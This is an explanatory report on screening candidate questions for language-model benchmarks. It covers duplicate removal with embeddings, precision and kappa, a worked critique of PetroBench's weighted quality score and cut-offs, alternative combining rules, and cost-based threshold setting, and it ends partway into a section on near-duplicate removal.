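# Screening questions for language-model benchmarks: duplicate removal, quality scores, cut-offs and expert review

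## What it means to screen benchmark questions

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions and a method for marking the answers. Testers give several models the same questions and compare their scores, usually accuracy, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to solve grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with a stored answer, and together they stand for multi-step mathematical reasoning. The questions are in effect a sample of all those the builders could have asked, so a score means little if the sample is unrepresentative or the questions are bad.

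Screening covers all the checks that builders use before release to decide whether to keep a candidate question, repair it, send it to experts or drop it. Each question comes with an answer key, the answer that counts as correct. A fixed-answer question, such as a multiple-choice or true/false item, has a key that a program can match against the reply. An open-ended question is answered in free text, and its key is a reference answer or marking guide that a person or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to rate questions or answers) has to apply.

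### Where candidate questions come from

Builders wrote new questions by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. They reused earlier benchmarks for 42.6%, took material from human exams and other existing sources for 38.2%, and had language models generate questions for 31.2%. The shares overlap because only a third of the benchmarks relied on a single source. Questions written by hand may come from subject experts or from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. *PetroBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,200 petroleum-engineering questions screened with one published rule. The questions come from university finals, textbook exercises, online documents and qualification exams.

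Exam boards, human writers and language models all produce repetitive questions. Exam boards reuse questions from year to year. In the Chilean teacher exams collected for *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues, 2025), more than 30% of the questions in many years also appeared in another year. Human writers can write many questions to the same formula. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, contains 119 on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, which *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) attributes to badly aligned incentives for the writers. For models, *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (2025) found low diversity when builders repeatedly used the same general prompt, and *YourBench* (2025) found that some of the models whose questions were most often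 valid also wrote the least varied ones.

Faults in questions often have ordinary causes, such as careless copying. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark covering 285 graduate subjects, at first relied on exercise websites, and correcting the wrong answers copied from them took much time and money. Copying can also damage a sound question. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues examined MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They found questions whose second line had become option A, pushing the real option D off the end. Others had no correct option, perhaps because someone had cut five options to four and removed the right one. Errors can also spread after publication. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), Land and Bikel traced mistakes in GSM8K and other sources into later benchmarks that had reused them unchanged.

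### One question, four defects

An invented example is the question "Which of these planets has the shortest year? (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars, (D) Earth." The correct answer is B. The table shows four ways the question might appear in a raw pool.

| Defect | The question in the pool | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Same wording and options, but the key is D | A model that knows the answer loses the mark |
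| Ambiguous wording | "Which of these planets goes round fastest?" Key: B | Mercury orbits the Sun fastest, but Earth spins fastest on its axis |
| Giveaway option | "Which planet has the shortest year? (A) the Sun, (B) Mercury, (C) the Moon, (D) Halley's Comet" | Only one option is a planet, so the mark requires no knowledge of years |
| Near-duplicate | "Which of these planets takes the least time to travel once round the Sun?" Same options and key | Nothing is wrong with it alone, but beside the original it counts one fact twice |

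In this report, a faulty question is one with a wrong answer key, ambiguous or incomplete wording, or marking that rejects correct answers. Marking can invalidate more questions than wrong keys or poor wording do. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) checked the first 100 GSM8K questions as marked by a public leaderboard and found about 30 invalid, 93% of them only because of the marking.

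The giveaway version measures very little, though it is not faulty in this sense. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, looks for giveaways by showing a model the options without the question. A strong model may pick the right option by working out from the options what the question must have been, so the toolkit counts a giveaway only when the model picks the right option and its guess at the question is wrong.

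### The usual order of steps

Benchmark builders tend to run quick checks first and leave expert review for last because expert time is scarce. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) reports that automated drafting and initial checks reduce the expert time each benchmark needs. Reviewers for *SuperGPQA* spent over 30 minutes on each question they examined. At that rate, 1,000 questions would take more than 500 hours.

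The first step is cleaning, which uses simple rules and a quick read to find garbled characters, missing options and empty answer fields. All four planet questions would pass this step because each is well formed.

Duplicate removal compares questions with one another, usually by a measure of similarity. It should catch a question that repeats another in different words. It doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so if one copy is keyed B and the other D, the builder may well keep the wrong one.

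Rules, people or an LLM judge then rate each question on qualities such as clarity, relevance and completeness. A judge that reads the options has a fair chance of noticing a giveaway, such as only one option being a planet when the question asks for one. It can notice a wrong answer key only if it knows the answer or has the source. Builders often combine several ratings into a composite quality score, usually a weighted sum, and then set a cut-off, the value at which a question's treatment changes. The cut-off adds no information about the question. A question with a perfect layout and a wrong key can still get a respectable composite score, which doesn't show that the key is wrong.

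In checks with model answers, the builder has several models attempt the question and looks for odd results. If nearly all of them choose Mercury and the key lists Earth, the builder should recheck the key. The check misses the giveaway version, because every model gets it right, and it misses the ambiguous version if all the models happen to interpret it as a question about orbits. It can also miss a wrong key. *SuperGPQA* reports that leading models often gave the same wrong answers as the exercise websites, which would make a wrong key look correct. A sound question that is very hard, however, will look suspicious.

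Expert review is the only step in which someone can check the answer key against knowledge of the subject. Experts can't easily spot near-duplicates scattered through thousands of items, though, and they can rely on the same bad source as everyone else, as some expert annotators did when they trusted the exercise websites.

Benchmarks differ in the order of expert review and automatic checks, and in what happens to questions that fail an automatic check. Lelièvre and colleagues put expert review first. They then ran the surviving questions through 36 models and found that 31 of them consistently missed about 10% of the set. When they inspected those questions, they found enough flaws to exclude them, which left 1,143 of the initial 9,978. In *MoveBench* (2026), a sports-coaching benchmark, any question that a model rates as moderate or high risk is removed and experts read only the rest,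 so good questions can be lost without anyone noticing. For *LG-Bench*, a life-sciences benchmark, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a committee of three models reject some weak questions and send others to experts. In PetroBench, experts see only the questions that an earlier check has flagged.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Most automated searches for near-duplicates rest on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Real lists are long; *Physics-R1* (2026), an audit of physics questions, used 1,024 numbers per problem. Two are enough for the arithmetic. Suppose that the first number is high for texts about planets and the second for texts about lengths of time. (The numbers in a real embedding have no such tidy meanings.)

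Let the original planet question be (4, 3) and its reworded twin (3, 4). A question about the largest planet is (5, 0), and one about how long to boil an egg is (0, 5). Drawn as arrows from the origin, all four have length 5. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

For the original and its twin, this gives (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. A value of 1 would mean the arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths. The original scores 20/25 = 0.80 against the largest-planet question and 15/25 = 0.60 against the egg question. With a cut-off of 0.90, the builder would remove the twin and keep the rest.

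A high similarity score does not always mean that two questions are duplicates. *Physics-R1* took 4,846 pairs with a similarity of at least 0.85 and had an LLM judge sort them into close duplicates and different problems on the same topic. Every pair at 0.95 or above was a close duplicate, but only 1.5% of those between 0.85 and 0.87 were, so a builder who deleted questions in that lower range would mostly remove distinct ones. Some duplicates, such as the same problem with new numbers or in another language, may score below 0.85 and be missed. A distinct question can also look like a duplicate. "Which of these planets has the longest year?" differs from the original by one word but tests another fact.

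The scale of similarity scores also depends on the embedding model and the material, so a cut-off means little outside the setting it was chosen for. Haas and colleagues settled on 0.77 with one model, while *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used 0.90 with another.

### Precision, recall and kappa

Judging a screen requires knowing which questions are actually faulty. Suppose a screen has sorted 1,000 questions and experts then examine all of them.

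| | Faulty | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 faulty questions, and a screen flags 80 questions, 60 of which are faulty. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are faulty, which is 60/80 or 75%. Recall is the share of faulty questions that the screen flagged, which is 60/100 or 60%.

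The screen and the experts agree on 940 of the 1,000 questions, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. A screen that flagged 8% of the questions at random would agree with the experts, who flagged 10%, on about 83.6% of them, since 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.836. Cohen's kappa divides the screen's improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.63. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

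Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when faults are rare. On one set of student exam questions, Balepur and colleagues found that always answering "no flaw" was right in 92.5% of cases, while GPT-5 as judge was right in 87.1%. Judged by accuracy, the method that never finds a flaw was better, but its kappa was 0, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.

A screen with high precision can still miss many bad questions. Land and Bikel used patterns in the answers of 114 models to flag 874 questions. About 81% of these were mislabelled or had no single right answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Since there were some 18,000 unflagged questions, the screen caught roughly 700 bad questions and missed about 540, a recall of a little over one half. These figures are approximate because the labels came from a language model. Human annotators can disagree too. When annotators working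 with Gema and colleagues judged whether MMLU questions contained an error, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

### The two errors and what they cost

A screen can keep a faulty question or drop a good one. The screen in the table kept 40 faulty questions and, if flagged questions are removed, dropped 20 good ones.

If all 40 have wrong keys, a perfect model scores 880 out of 920, or 95.7%. A larger benchmark with the same proportion of faults has the same ceiling. *HLE-Verified* (2026) points out that the distortion is worse when faults are not spread at random. A model that has memorised the wrong answers scores higher because of them. When Haas and colleagues removed ambiguous questions, corrected answers and allowed sensible ranges for numerical ones, the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4.

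Dropping good questions makes a benchmark less precise as an estimate of how a model would do on similar questions in general. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes this general accuracy from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. For a model that answers 70% correctly, it is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 4.6 with 100.

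A stricter screen might flag 200 of the 1,000 questions and catch 85 of the 100 faulty ones. It would drop 115 good questions instead of 20. The faulty share of the remaining questions would fall from 4.3% to 1.9%, while the standard error would rise only from 1.5 to 1.6 points. In a pool of 100 with the same proportions, the standard error would rise from 4.8 to 5.1 points. By these figures, a stricter screen reduces precision only slightly, and less in a large pool. But the effect on the benchmark also depends on which good questions are removed. If the screen tends to remove hard or unusual ones, the benchmark becomes easier and narrower, and a small benchmark with five questions on a topic may lose the topic altogether. The builders of a small benchmark can avoid this by sending every flagged question to an expert, though this would be expensive for a large one. A false alarm then takes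 half an hour to review, but the question is kept.

How strict screening needs to be also depends on what the questions are for. A wrong answer key that lowers every model's score equally does little harm to a ranking, but it invalidates a claim that a model has reached 98%. Training data can tolerate more errors because, as Land and Bikel note, noise in preference labels averages out over many examples, whereas benchmark scoring relies on each label being correct. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes a student-built benchmark with a strict rule that any question reviewers still disagree about after revision is removed, even though some of those questions may have been sound.

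## Formal analysis of weighted quality scores and cut-offs

Much of what a composite quality score and its cut-off will do can be calculated before anyone rates a question. PetroBench is a good example because Wang and colleagues published their rule, including its weights and cut-offs.

### PetroBench's rule

The builders first cleaned the question pool using table filters, automated comparisons and manual proofreading. They standardised text and units, merged duplicates, revised ambiguous questions and looked for missing or mislabelled answers. They then gave each question three ratings between 0 and 1.

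| Rating | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and clarity | 50% | Whether the question has the background and engineering constraints it needs and a complete answer field; for fixed-answer questions, also the number and format of the options and any logical conflicts |
| Domain relevance | 25% | Whether it belongs to a core petroleum field such as drilling or reservoir engineering, with a penalty for general energy knowledge |
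| Semantic redundancy | 25% | How similar it is to other questions; above 50%, it also gets a flag |

The score is the weighted sum:

quality score = 0.50 × structure + 0.25 × relevance + 0.25 × redundancy

The builders reject any question that scores below 0.6. Of the remaining questions, an open-ended one without a redundancy flag goes straight into the benchmark, and one with a flag goes to a panel of petroleum specialists, who can revise it, hold it for further review or remove it. Several models attempt each remaining fixed-answer question. If they consistently get it wrong, it goes to the panel, and otherwise it enters the benchmark. The builders also reject any question that lacks an essential structural part or a critical constraint, however high its weighted score.

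Wang and colleagues explain that automatic gating limits manual work and that the penalty for general energy knowledge keeps the benchmark specific to the industry. They give no reason for the 50/25/25 weights, the 0.6 cut-off or the 50% similarity flag. They chose the weights for marking open-ended answers more carefully, using the Delphi method, in which eight petroleum experts gave anonymous scores over two rounds until they reached a consensus. They also don't report how large the pool was at the start or how many questions each step removed, so readers can't tell whether the 0.6 cut-off excluded half the pool or almost nothing.

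### How the score treats copies and off-topic questions

As printed, the formula gives a question a higher score if it is duplicated. A perfectly structured, fully relevant question that resembles no other scores 0.50 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75. If the pool contains an exact copy of it, both score 1.00. A fully relevant question with a structure rating of 0.6 scores 0.55 and is excluded if it is unique, but scores 0.80 and is kept if it has an exact copy.

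The published rule uses the same symbol for the redundancy rating in the score and in the flag. The flag applies when the value is above 50%, which makes sense only if a high value means redundant. The builders may well have reversed the rating before adding it to the score, so that 1 meant unique, but either the formula or the flag still needs correcting.

Reversing the rating removes the reward for copies, but they can still pass the cut-off of 0.6. A well-formed, relevant copy now scores 0.50 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.75. A well-formed, unique question with no relevance to petroleum engineering gets the same score, from 0.50 + 0 + 0.25. If that question's uniqueness rating were only 0.4, it would still reach the cut-off exactly.

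The weights explain why. If a question is perfect except for one rating, s, which has weight w, its score is 1 − w(1 − s). It falls below a cut-off c only when

s < 1 − (1 − c)/w

For structure, with w = 0.50 and c = 0.6, the limit is 0.2, so a question with a structure rating below 0.2 always fails. For relevance and redundancy, with w = 0.25, the limit is −0.6, and no rating is that low. One bad rating can exclude an otherwise perfect question only if that rating's weight is greater than 1 − c, which here is 0.4. Wang and colleagues could have made this possible for all three ratings by raising the cut-off above 0.75, but then a question rated 0.75 on everything would also fail.

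Other parts of the procedure make up for some of this. The earlier cleaning should have removed most exact copies, and the flag sends redundant open-ended questions to the panel even when their score is high. But the published route for fixed-answer questions doesn't use the flag, so a duplicated multiple-choice question goes on to the model check, where nobody has a reason to reject it if the models answer it correctly.

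None of the three ratings covers whether the answer key is correct. The structure rating includes whether the answer field is complete, but a complete field can contain a wrong answer. A wrong key therefore leaves the score unchanged, whatever the weights.

### Three ways to combine the same ratings

A weighted sum is a compensatory rule: a high rating on one quality can make up for a low one on another. Under a veto rule, failing any one requirement excludes the question. A weighted geometric mean lies between the two. It multiplies the ratings instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

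score = structure^0.50 × relevance^0.25 × uniqueness^0.25

The table applies all three to the same four invented questions. Uniqueness is 1 minus redundancy. The cut-off is 0.6 for both the sum and the geometric mean, and the veto rule requires every rating to be at least 0.5.

| Question | Structure, relevance, uniqueness | Weighted sum | Veto rule | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound drilling question | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00, keep | Keep | 1.00, keep |
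| Exact copy of another question | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75, keep | Drop | 0, drop |
| Well-written question about solar panels | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75, keep | Drop | 0, drop |
| Good question on the edge of the field | 0.9, 0.45, 0.9 | 0.79, keep | Drop | 0.76, keep |

The weighted sum keeps all four questions, including the copy and the solar question. The veto rule removes those two but also drops the good question on the edge of the field, because one of its ratings is 0.05 too low. The geometric mean sorts the four as most builders would want, though it is less strict than its rejection of zero ratings suggests. If the solar question were rated 0.2 for relevance instead of 0, its geometric mean would be 0.67 and it would pass. With its other ratings perfect, it would fail only if its relevance were below 0.13. A dull question rated 0.55 on all three qualities passes the veto rule but fails the other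 two rules.

Duplicates also cause a problem for the veto rule. Both questions in a duplicate pair have a uniqueness rating of 0, so a veto on uniqueness would remove both, and the benchmark would lose the topic. Unlike clarity and relevance, redundancy is a property of a pair of questions. A builder therefore has to choose which copy to keep before rating anything, or treat the redundancy rating as a reason to compare questions instead of a mark against each of them.

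### When each rule is defensible

Economists and statisticians faced the same choice when they began combining measures of income, health or pollution into a single index for each country. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that the weights in a weighted sum determine how much gain in one measure offsets a loss in another, although people usually think of them as showing importance. In PetroBench, a gain of 0.1 in structure offsets a loss of 0.2 in relevance, at any point on the scale.

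A fixed rate of exchange between qualities is reasonable only under preference independence, meaning that how much of one quality is worth giving up for another does not depend on the remaining qualities. The OECD handbook calls this a very strong condition and gives a counterexample from ecology, in which several acidifying pollutants together harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects. Benchmark questions also violate the condition. In a petroleum benchmark, clearer wording improves a relevant question but does not make a question about solar panels any more useful.

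The handbook also shows how a sum can hide an imbalance. Two countries that score 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 on four equally weighted indicators have the same total, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. One more point on a weak indicator would raise the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while one more point on any indicator would raise the second's by only 4%. The United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, it did so because the old formula treated income, education and life expectancy as perfect substitutes. A geometric mean also helps a builder who repairs weak questions, because it directs effort to each question's worst defect. The handbook advises against both sums and geometric means where no gain in one quality should make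 up for a loss in another.

Clarity can't make up for a wrong answer key or a missing option in a benchmark question, so a veto is the right rule for such defects. Wang and colleagues use one for questions that lack an essential part. They also use one when marking answers. If a model's answer violates a physical law, its accuracy mark becomes 0 and its total can't exceed 2 out of 10.

The argument for the weighted sum is that it reduces the effect of errors in the ratings. Suppose each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the true value) of 0.1. Under a veto rule that requires 0.5 on each of three qualities, a question that deserves 0.6 on all three has an 84% chance of passing each test, but only a 60% chance of passing all three. In PetroBench's weighted sum, the errors partly cancel, so the error in the total has a standard deviation of 0.1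 × √(0.50² + 0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.061. With the same cut-off of 0.5, the question passes 95% of the time.

A decision that combines several vetoes can be unreliable even when each test is reliable. Medical students at Heidelberg had to pass each of three exams, two written and one practical. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, found that each exam measured students well, with a reliability (the share of score variation that reflects real differences between people) above 0.75. Yet the combined decision agreed with the students' true standing at a kappa of only 0.49. This was partly due to the veto rule and partly because only seven of the 147 students failed any part, which made kappa low even for the single exams. Benchmark builders who expect few faulty questions face the same difficulty.

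Employers choose between the same rules when they hire. They can add up each applicant's results on all the tests, or set a series of hurdles that applicants must clear one at a time. In *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*, Ock and Oswald (2018) describe the sum as generally more reliable, but explain that employers often prefer hurdles because giving every test to every applicant is slow and expensive.

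*Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, part of the documentation for the statistics package personnelSelectionUtility, gives figures for an employer hiring 100 of 500 applicants. With the sum, everyone takes all the tests, at a total cost of $500,000. With hurdles, everyone takes tests costing $100 per person, and only the best quarter go on to a $900 interview, for a total of $162,500. The expected performance of the people hired is 0.586 standard deviations above the average applicant with the sum and 0.570 with hurdles. Hurdles are certain to save two thirds of the cost, but the difference in performance is smaller than the simulation's random error, which is about 0.03 because it selected only 1,000 cases.

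For a benchmark, the two arguments support different rules for different qualities. Missing options, an empty answer field and exact copies are easy to detect with little error, so a veto removes few good questions and leaves less work for the later steps. Clarity and relevance are matters of degree, and the people or models who rate them make mistakes, so it makes sense to sum the ratings and let the errors cancel. A wrong key makes a question unusable, but checking keys takes a lot of work, so this veto should come late, when fewer questions are left to check.

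### Choosing weights and finding out what they do

Nobody has found an objective way to choose weights. The OECD handbook calls them value judgements, whichever method produces them, and asks builders to be open about the process. One common method is to give experts a fixed number of points, such as 100, to divide among the qualities. Another is to weight all the qualities equally, but the handbook warns that this can disguise a lack of evidence.

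Equal weights often do nearly as well as the best ones. In the hiring example from personnelSelectionUtility, an equally weighted sum of four tests has a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, and the best weights would raise that to 0.46. To find the best weights, an employer needs to know how well each test predicts performance. A benchmark builder would need a set of questions that experts had already judged good or faulty. Without such a set, there is little basis for preferring weights of 50/25/25 to equal thirds.

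A component's stated weight may be a poor guide to its influence on the score. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. Publications have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 7, while the other two each have a variance of 1. If the three are uncorrelated, publications account for 77.8% of the variation in the final score, measured by squared correlation, and teaching and administration for 11.1% each. (The paper gives 1.6% for each of these two, but the shares of uncorrelated measures have to add up to 100%.) Publications therefore count seven times as much as either of the others, although the dean believes that all three count equally.

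PetroBench's structure rating may have the opposite problem. It has half the weight, but the builders had already cleaned the pool and they rejected incomplete questions outright, so most of the remaining questions probably had similar, high ratings. Suppose that the standard deviations are 0.05 for structure, 0.30 for relevance and 0.20 for uniqueness, and that the ratings are uncorrelated. Multiplied by their weights, these become 0.025, 0.075 and 0.05. The shares of the variance in the score are then:

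| Rating | Stated weight | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 50% | 7% |
| Relevance | 25% | 64% |
| Uniqueness | 25% | 29% |

A rating that hardly varies also excludes almost no questions. If nearly every question has a structure rating of 0.98, structure adds 0.49 to every score. The other two ratings then need to add only 0.11 to reach the cut-off, which they do whenever they sum to at least 0.44. With redundancy reversed, a question would fail only if it were almost off-topic and almost a copy. Wang and colleagues don't publish the ratings, so the real shares are unknown.

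Standardising the ratings, or rescaling them so that each has the same variance, corrects for unequal spread but not for correlation. If the dean's three measures each have a variance of 1 but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, those two each have a squared correlation of 0.657 with the final score, compared with 0.227 for publications. An LLM judge could similarly rate clarity, completeness and precision from one overall impression of a question. The three ratings would then rise and fall together, and the score would mostly reflect that impression. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that stated weights hardly ever matched actual influence.

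Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, propose a correction that multiplies the intended weights by the inverse of the ratings' correlation matrix, so that each rating's correlation with the final score is proportional to its intended weight. In their simulated data, two of five indicators had double weight, so each should have shared four times as much variance with the score as each of the others. The corrected score always achieved this ratio, whereas an ordinary weighted sum did so only when the correlations between indicators were nearly equal.

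The correction can produce negative weights. Suppose two standardised ratings correlate at 0.8 and the builder wants the first to correlate twice as strongly with the score as the second. The formula gives them coefficients in the ratio 2 to −1, so a better rating on the second quality would lower a question's score. No builder could defend that to the person who wrote the question. Paruolo and colleagues also found that, for most of the indices they studied, no set of non-negative weights would have produced the stated importance.

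A simpler option is for the benchmark builder to keep the weights and report how much each rating affects the decisions. The builder could set each rating in turn to its average and count how many decisions change. This would show whether a stated weight of 50% matters in practice, and it takes only a few lines of code and no new ratings.

### Rating error near the cut-off

Ratings from people and models contain errors, and the cut-off is where the errors matter most. Suppose that the composite score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A question that truly deserves 0.65 is half a standard deviation above the 0.6 cut-off, and it fails about 31% of the time. The chances for other questions, assuming the errors follow a bell curve, are:

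| True worth | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exclusion | 84% | 69% | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2% |

This does more damage when more questions lie close to the cut-off. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, a 2026 simulation of exams, varied the number of exam questions and the spread of ability among the students. The accuracy of pass/fail decisions rose quickly with exam length when ability was evenly spread, and much more slowly when most students were near the pass mark. Likewise, a benchmark builder whose pool contains mostly middling questions should expect extra ratings to improve the decisions only slowly.

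Averaging repeated ratings reduces random error if the ratings are independent. With four ratings of each question, the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the question with a true score of 0.65 fails 16% of the time instead of 31%. But if an LLM judge misunderstands a technical term, it will probably do so in all four ratings, and averaging will not remove that error.

Examiners sometimes allow for error by moving the cut-off. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (2026) lowered each pass mark by one standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a score. This was calculated as SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of the scores and r is the reliability of the exam. A screen with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.75 would have a standard error of 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.6 would move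 to 0.5. A question with a true score of 0.6 would then pass 84% of the time instead of 50%, but a question with a true score of 0.5 would pass 50% of the time instead of 16%.

Lowering the cut-off is understandable for students, since failing a competent one is a serious wrong. A benchmark builder with a large pool can spare some good questions, so may prefer to raise it instead. The direction of the adjustment depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, not on the size of the error.

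Either adjustment requires an estimate of the error. A builder can get one by rating a sample of questions twice and dividing the standard deviation of the differences between the two ratings by √2. Wang and colleagues had people check a sample of the automatic difficulty labels but report no such check for the three quality ratings.

### Setting a cut-off from labelled questions

To justify a cut-off, a benchmark builder needs a sample of questions that experts have labelled good or faulty, and a judgement of how much worse it is to keep a faulty question than to drop a good one. Suppose experts have labelled 200 questions and found 20 faulty. The table uses invented counts to compare three possible cut-offs. The last three columns give the total penalty when dropping a good question adds 1 point and keeping a faulty one adds 1, 5 or 10.

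| Cut-off | Faulty kept | Good dropped | Cost at 1 : 1 | Cost at 5 : 1 | Cost at 10 : 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 4 | 18 | 74 | 144 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 13 | 22 | 58 | 103 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 38 | 43 | 63 | 88 |

For the same scores and labels, the best cut-off is 0.5 if keeping a faulty question is as bad as discarding a good one, 0.6 if it is five times worse, and 0.7 if it is ten times worse. Choosing a cut-off therefore implies a judgement about how bad each mistake is, even if the builder didn't make one deliberately.

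The same reasoning works for a single question. If P is the probability that the question is faulty, then at the middle ratio keeping it has an expected loss of 5 × P and dropping it has an expected loss of 1 − P. Dropping it has the lower expected loss when P is above 1/6, or about 17%. The rule therefore keeps questions scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, where 4 of the 29 in the labelled sample (14%) were faulty, and drops those scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, where 5 of the 14 (36%) were faulty.

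*Proposal of a ranking methodology for plant threats in the EU* describes a score that combines many criteria to decide which pests need further action. To set the cut-off, plant-health specialists took reference pests whose correct classification was known and chose the threshold that minimized the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. By their estimate, this threshold wrongly selects 19.1% of the pests that need no action and misses 9.3% of those that do.

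Minimising the sum of the two error rates treats keeping a faulty question as nine times as bad as removing a good one. This is because the sample of 200 questions has nine good questions for every faulty one, so each error on a faulty question changes its error rate nine times as much as an error on a good question does. This weighting leads to a cut-off of 0.7. A builder should decide deliberately how much worse one error is than the other.

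The labelled sample also has to contain the same share of faulty questions as the pool, or the builder has to correct for the difference. If experts labelled mostly suspicious questions, faults would look more common than they are and the cut-off would be too strict. WISE, an online teaching tool for statistics, includes a calculator that shows the necessary inputs: how common each group is, the mean and variance of its scores, the benefit of a correct decision and the harm from a wrong one.

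Small samples make the result uncertain. A 0.6 cut-off keeps 45% of the faulty questions, but with only 20 of them, the standard error is 11 percentage points. At the middle cost ratio, cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.7 differ by 5, the cost of a single faulty question, so one changed label could remove that difference. Wainer and Grabovsky (2017), in *The Cut-Score Operating Function*, recommend plotting the error rate against every possible cut-off, with a separate curve for each way of counting the costs. The steeper the curve, the more a small change in the cut-off affects the error rate. Grabovsky, Pace and Runyon (2021), in *Cut-Score Operating Function Extensions*, add penalties for each type of error and allow for examiners' uncertainty about where the true standard lies. Benchmark builders have that uncertainty too, since experts may disagree about whether an unclear question is faulty.

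A labelled sample can also show that no cut-off will work. If questions with wrong keys have the same distribution of scores as questions with right ones, a cut-off that removes 20% of the first group also removes 20% of the second. PetroBench's scores are likely to have this problem for questions that are otherwise well made, because none of the ratings depends on the key. A builder who finds this should change the ratings, since moving the cut-off would only change the benchmark's size.

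### Sending a middle band to experts

With two cut-offs instead of one, a builder can drop the questions with low scores, keep those with high scores and send the rest to experts. Suppose the cut-offs are 0.5 and 0.7 and the score again has an error of 0.1. A question with a true score of 0.65 would fail a single cut-off of 0.6 in 31% of cases. With two cut-offs, it has a 7% chance of being dropped without review, a 62% chance of going to an expert and a 31% chance of being accepted without review. The chance that a question with a true score of 0.55 enters the benchmark without review falls from 31% to 7%.

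In the labelled sample, the band contains 43 of the 200 questions, 9 of them faulty. If the experts judge all 43 correctly, the benchmark ends up with 5 faulty questions and loses 4 good ones, compared with 9 and 13 under a single cut-off of 0.6. If each faulty question left in the benchmark counts five times as much as a lost good one, the weighted total of errors falls from 58 to 29. The 43 reviews are worthwhile as long as the effort of each counts for less than about two thirds of a lost good question (29 / 43 = 0.67).

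Experts also make mistakes, which reduces the benefit of review. If they find only 6 of the 9 faulty questions in the band, the total loss is 44, and each review must count for less than a third of a lost good question to be worthwhile. At half an hour each, the 43 reviews take about 21 hours. For a pool of 10,000 questions with the same proportions, the reviews would take more than 1,000 hours.

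Fewer items also fall within a band around the cut-off on one composite score than within bands around several separate cut-offs. Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021), in *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, simulated 1,000 people who took a psychological test and failed if they scored more than one standard deviation below average. They counted anyone within 0.2 standard deviations of the boundary as unreliably classified. This was about 9% of people with one scale and 16% with two uncorrelated scales that each had a cut-off. With four scales, it can reach 25%. When the two scales correlated at 0.85, the share was 10%, since they measured almost the same thing. A builder who sets a veto on each of several uncertain ratings and sends every borderline item to experts will therefore need more expert time than one who combines the ratings first.

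PetroBench has no middle band of quality scores that sends a question to expert review. Its specialists review open-ended questions because of redundancy and fixed-answer questions because of the models' errors, regardless of how close the quality score is to 0.6. A good question that scores 0.59 is discarded without further review, while an open-ended question that scores 0.61 and has no redundancy flag enters the benchmark directly.

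## Builders' reports of near-duplicate removal

PetroBench's redundancy rating depends on a similarity measure that Wang and colleagues describe only briefly. They computed the semantic similarity between questions, then grouped and flagged questions that were more than 50% similar. Other builders explain which text they compared, how they chose a threshold and how many questions they removed, but few checked how many of the removed questions were duplicates or how many duplicates remained.

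### From identical text to shared meaning

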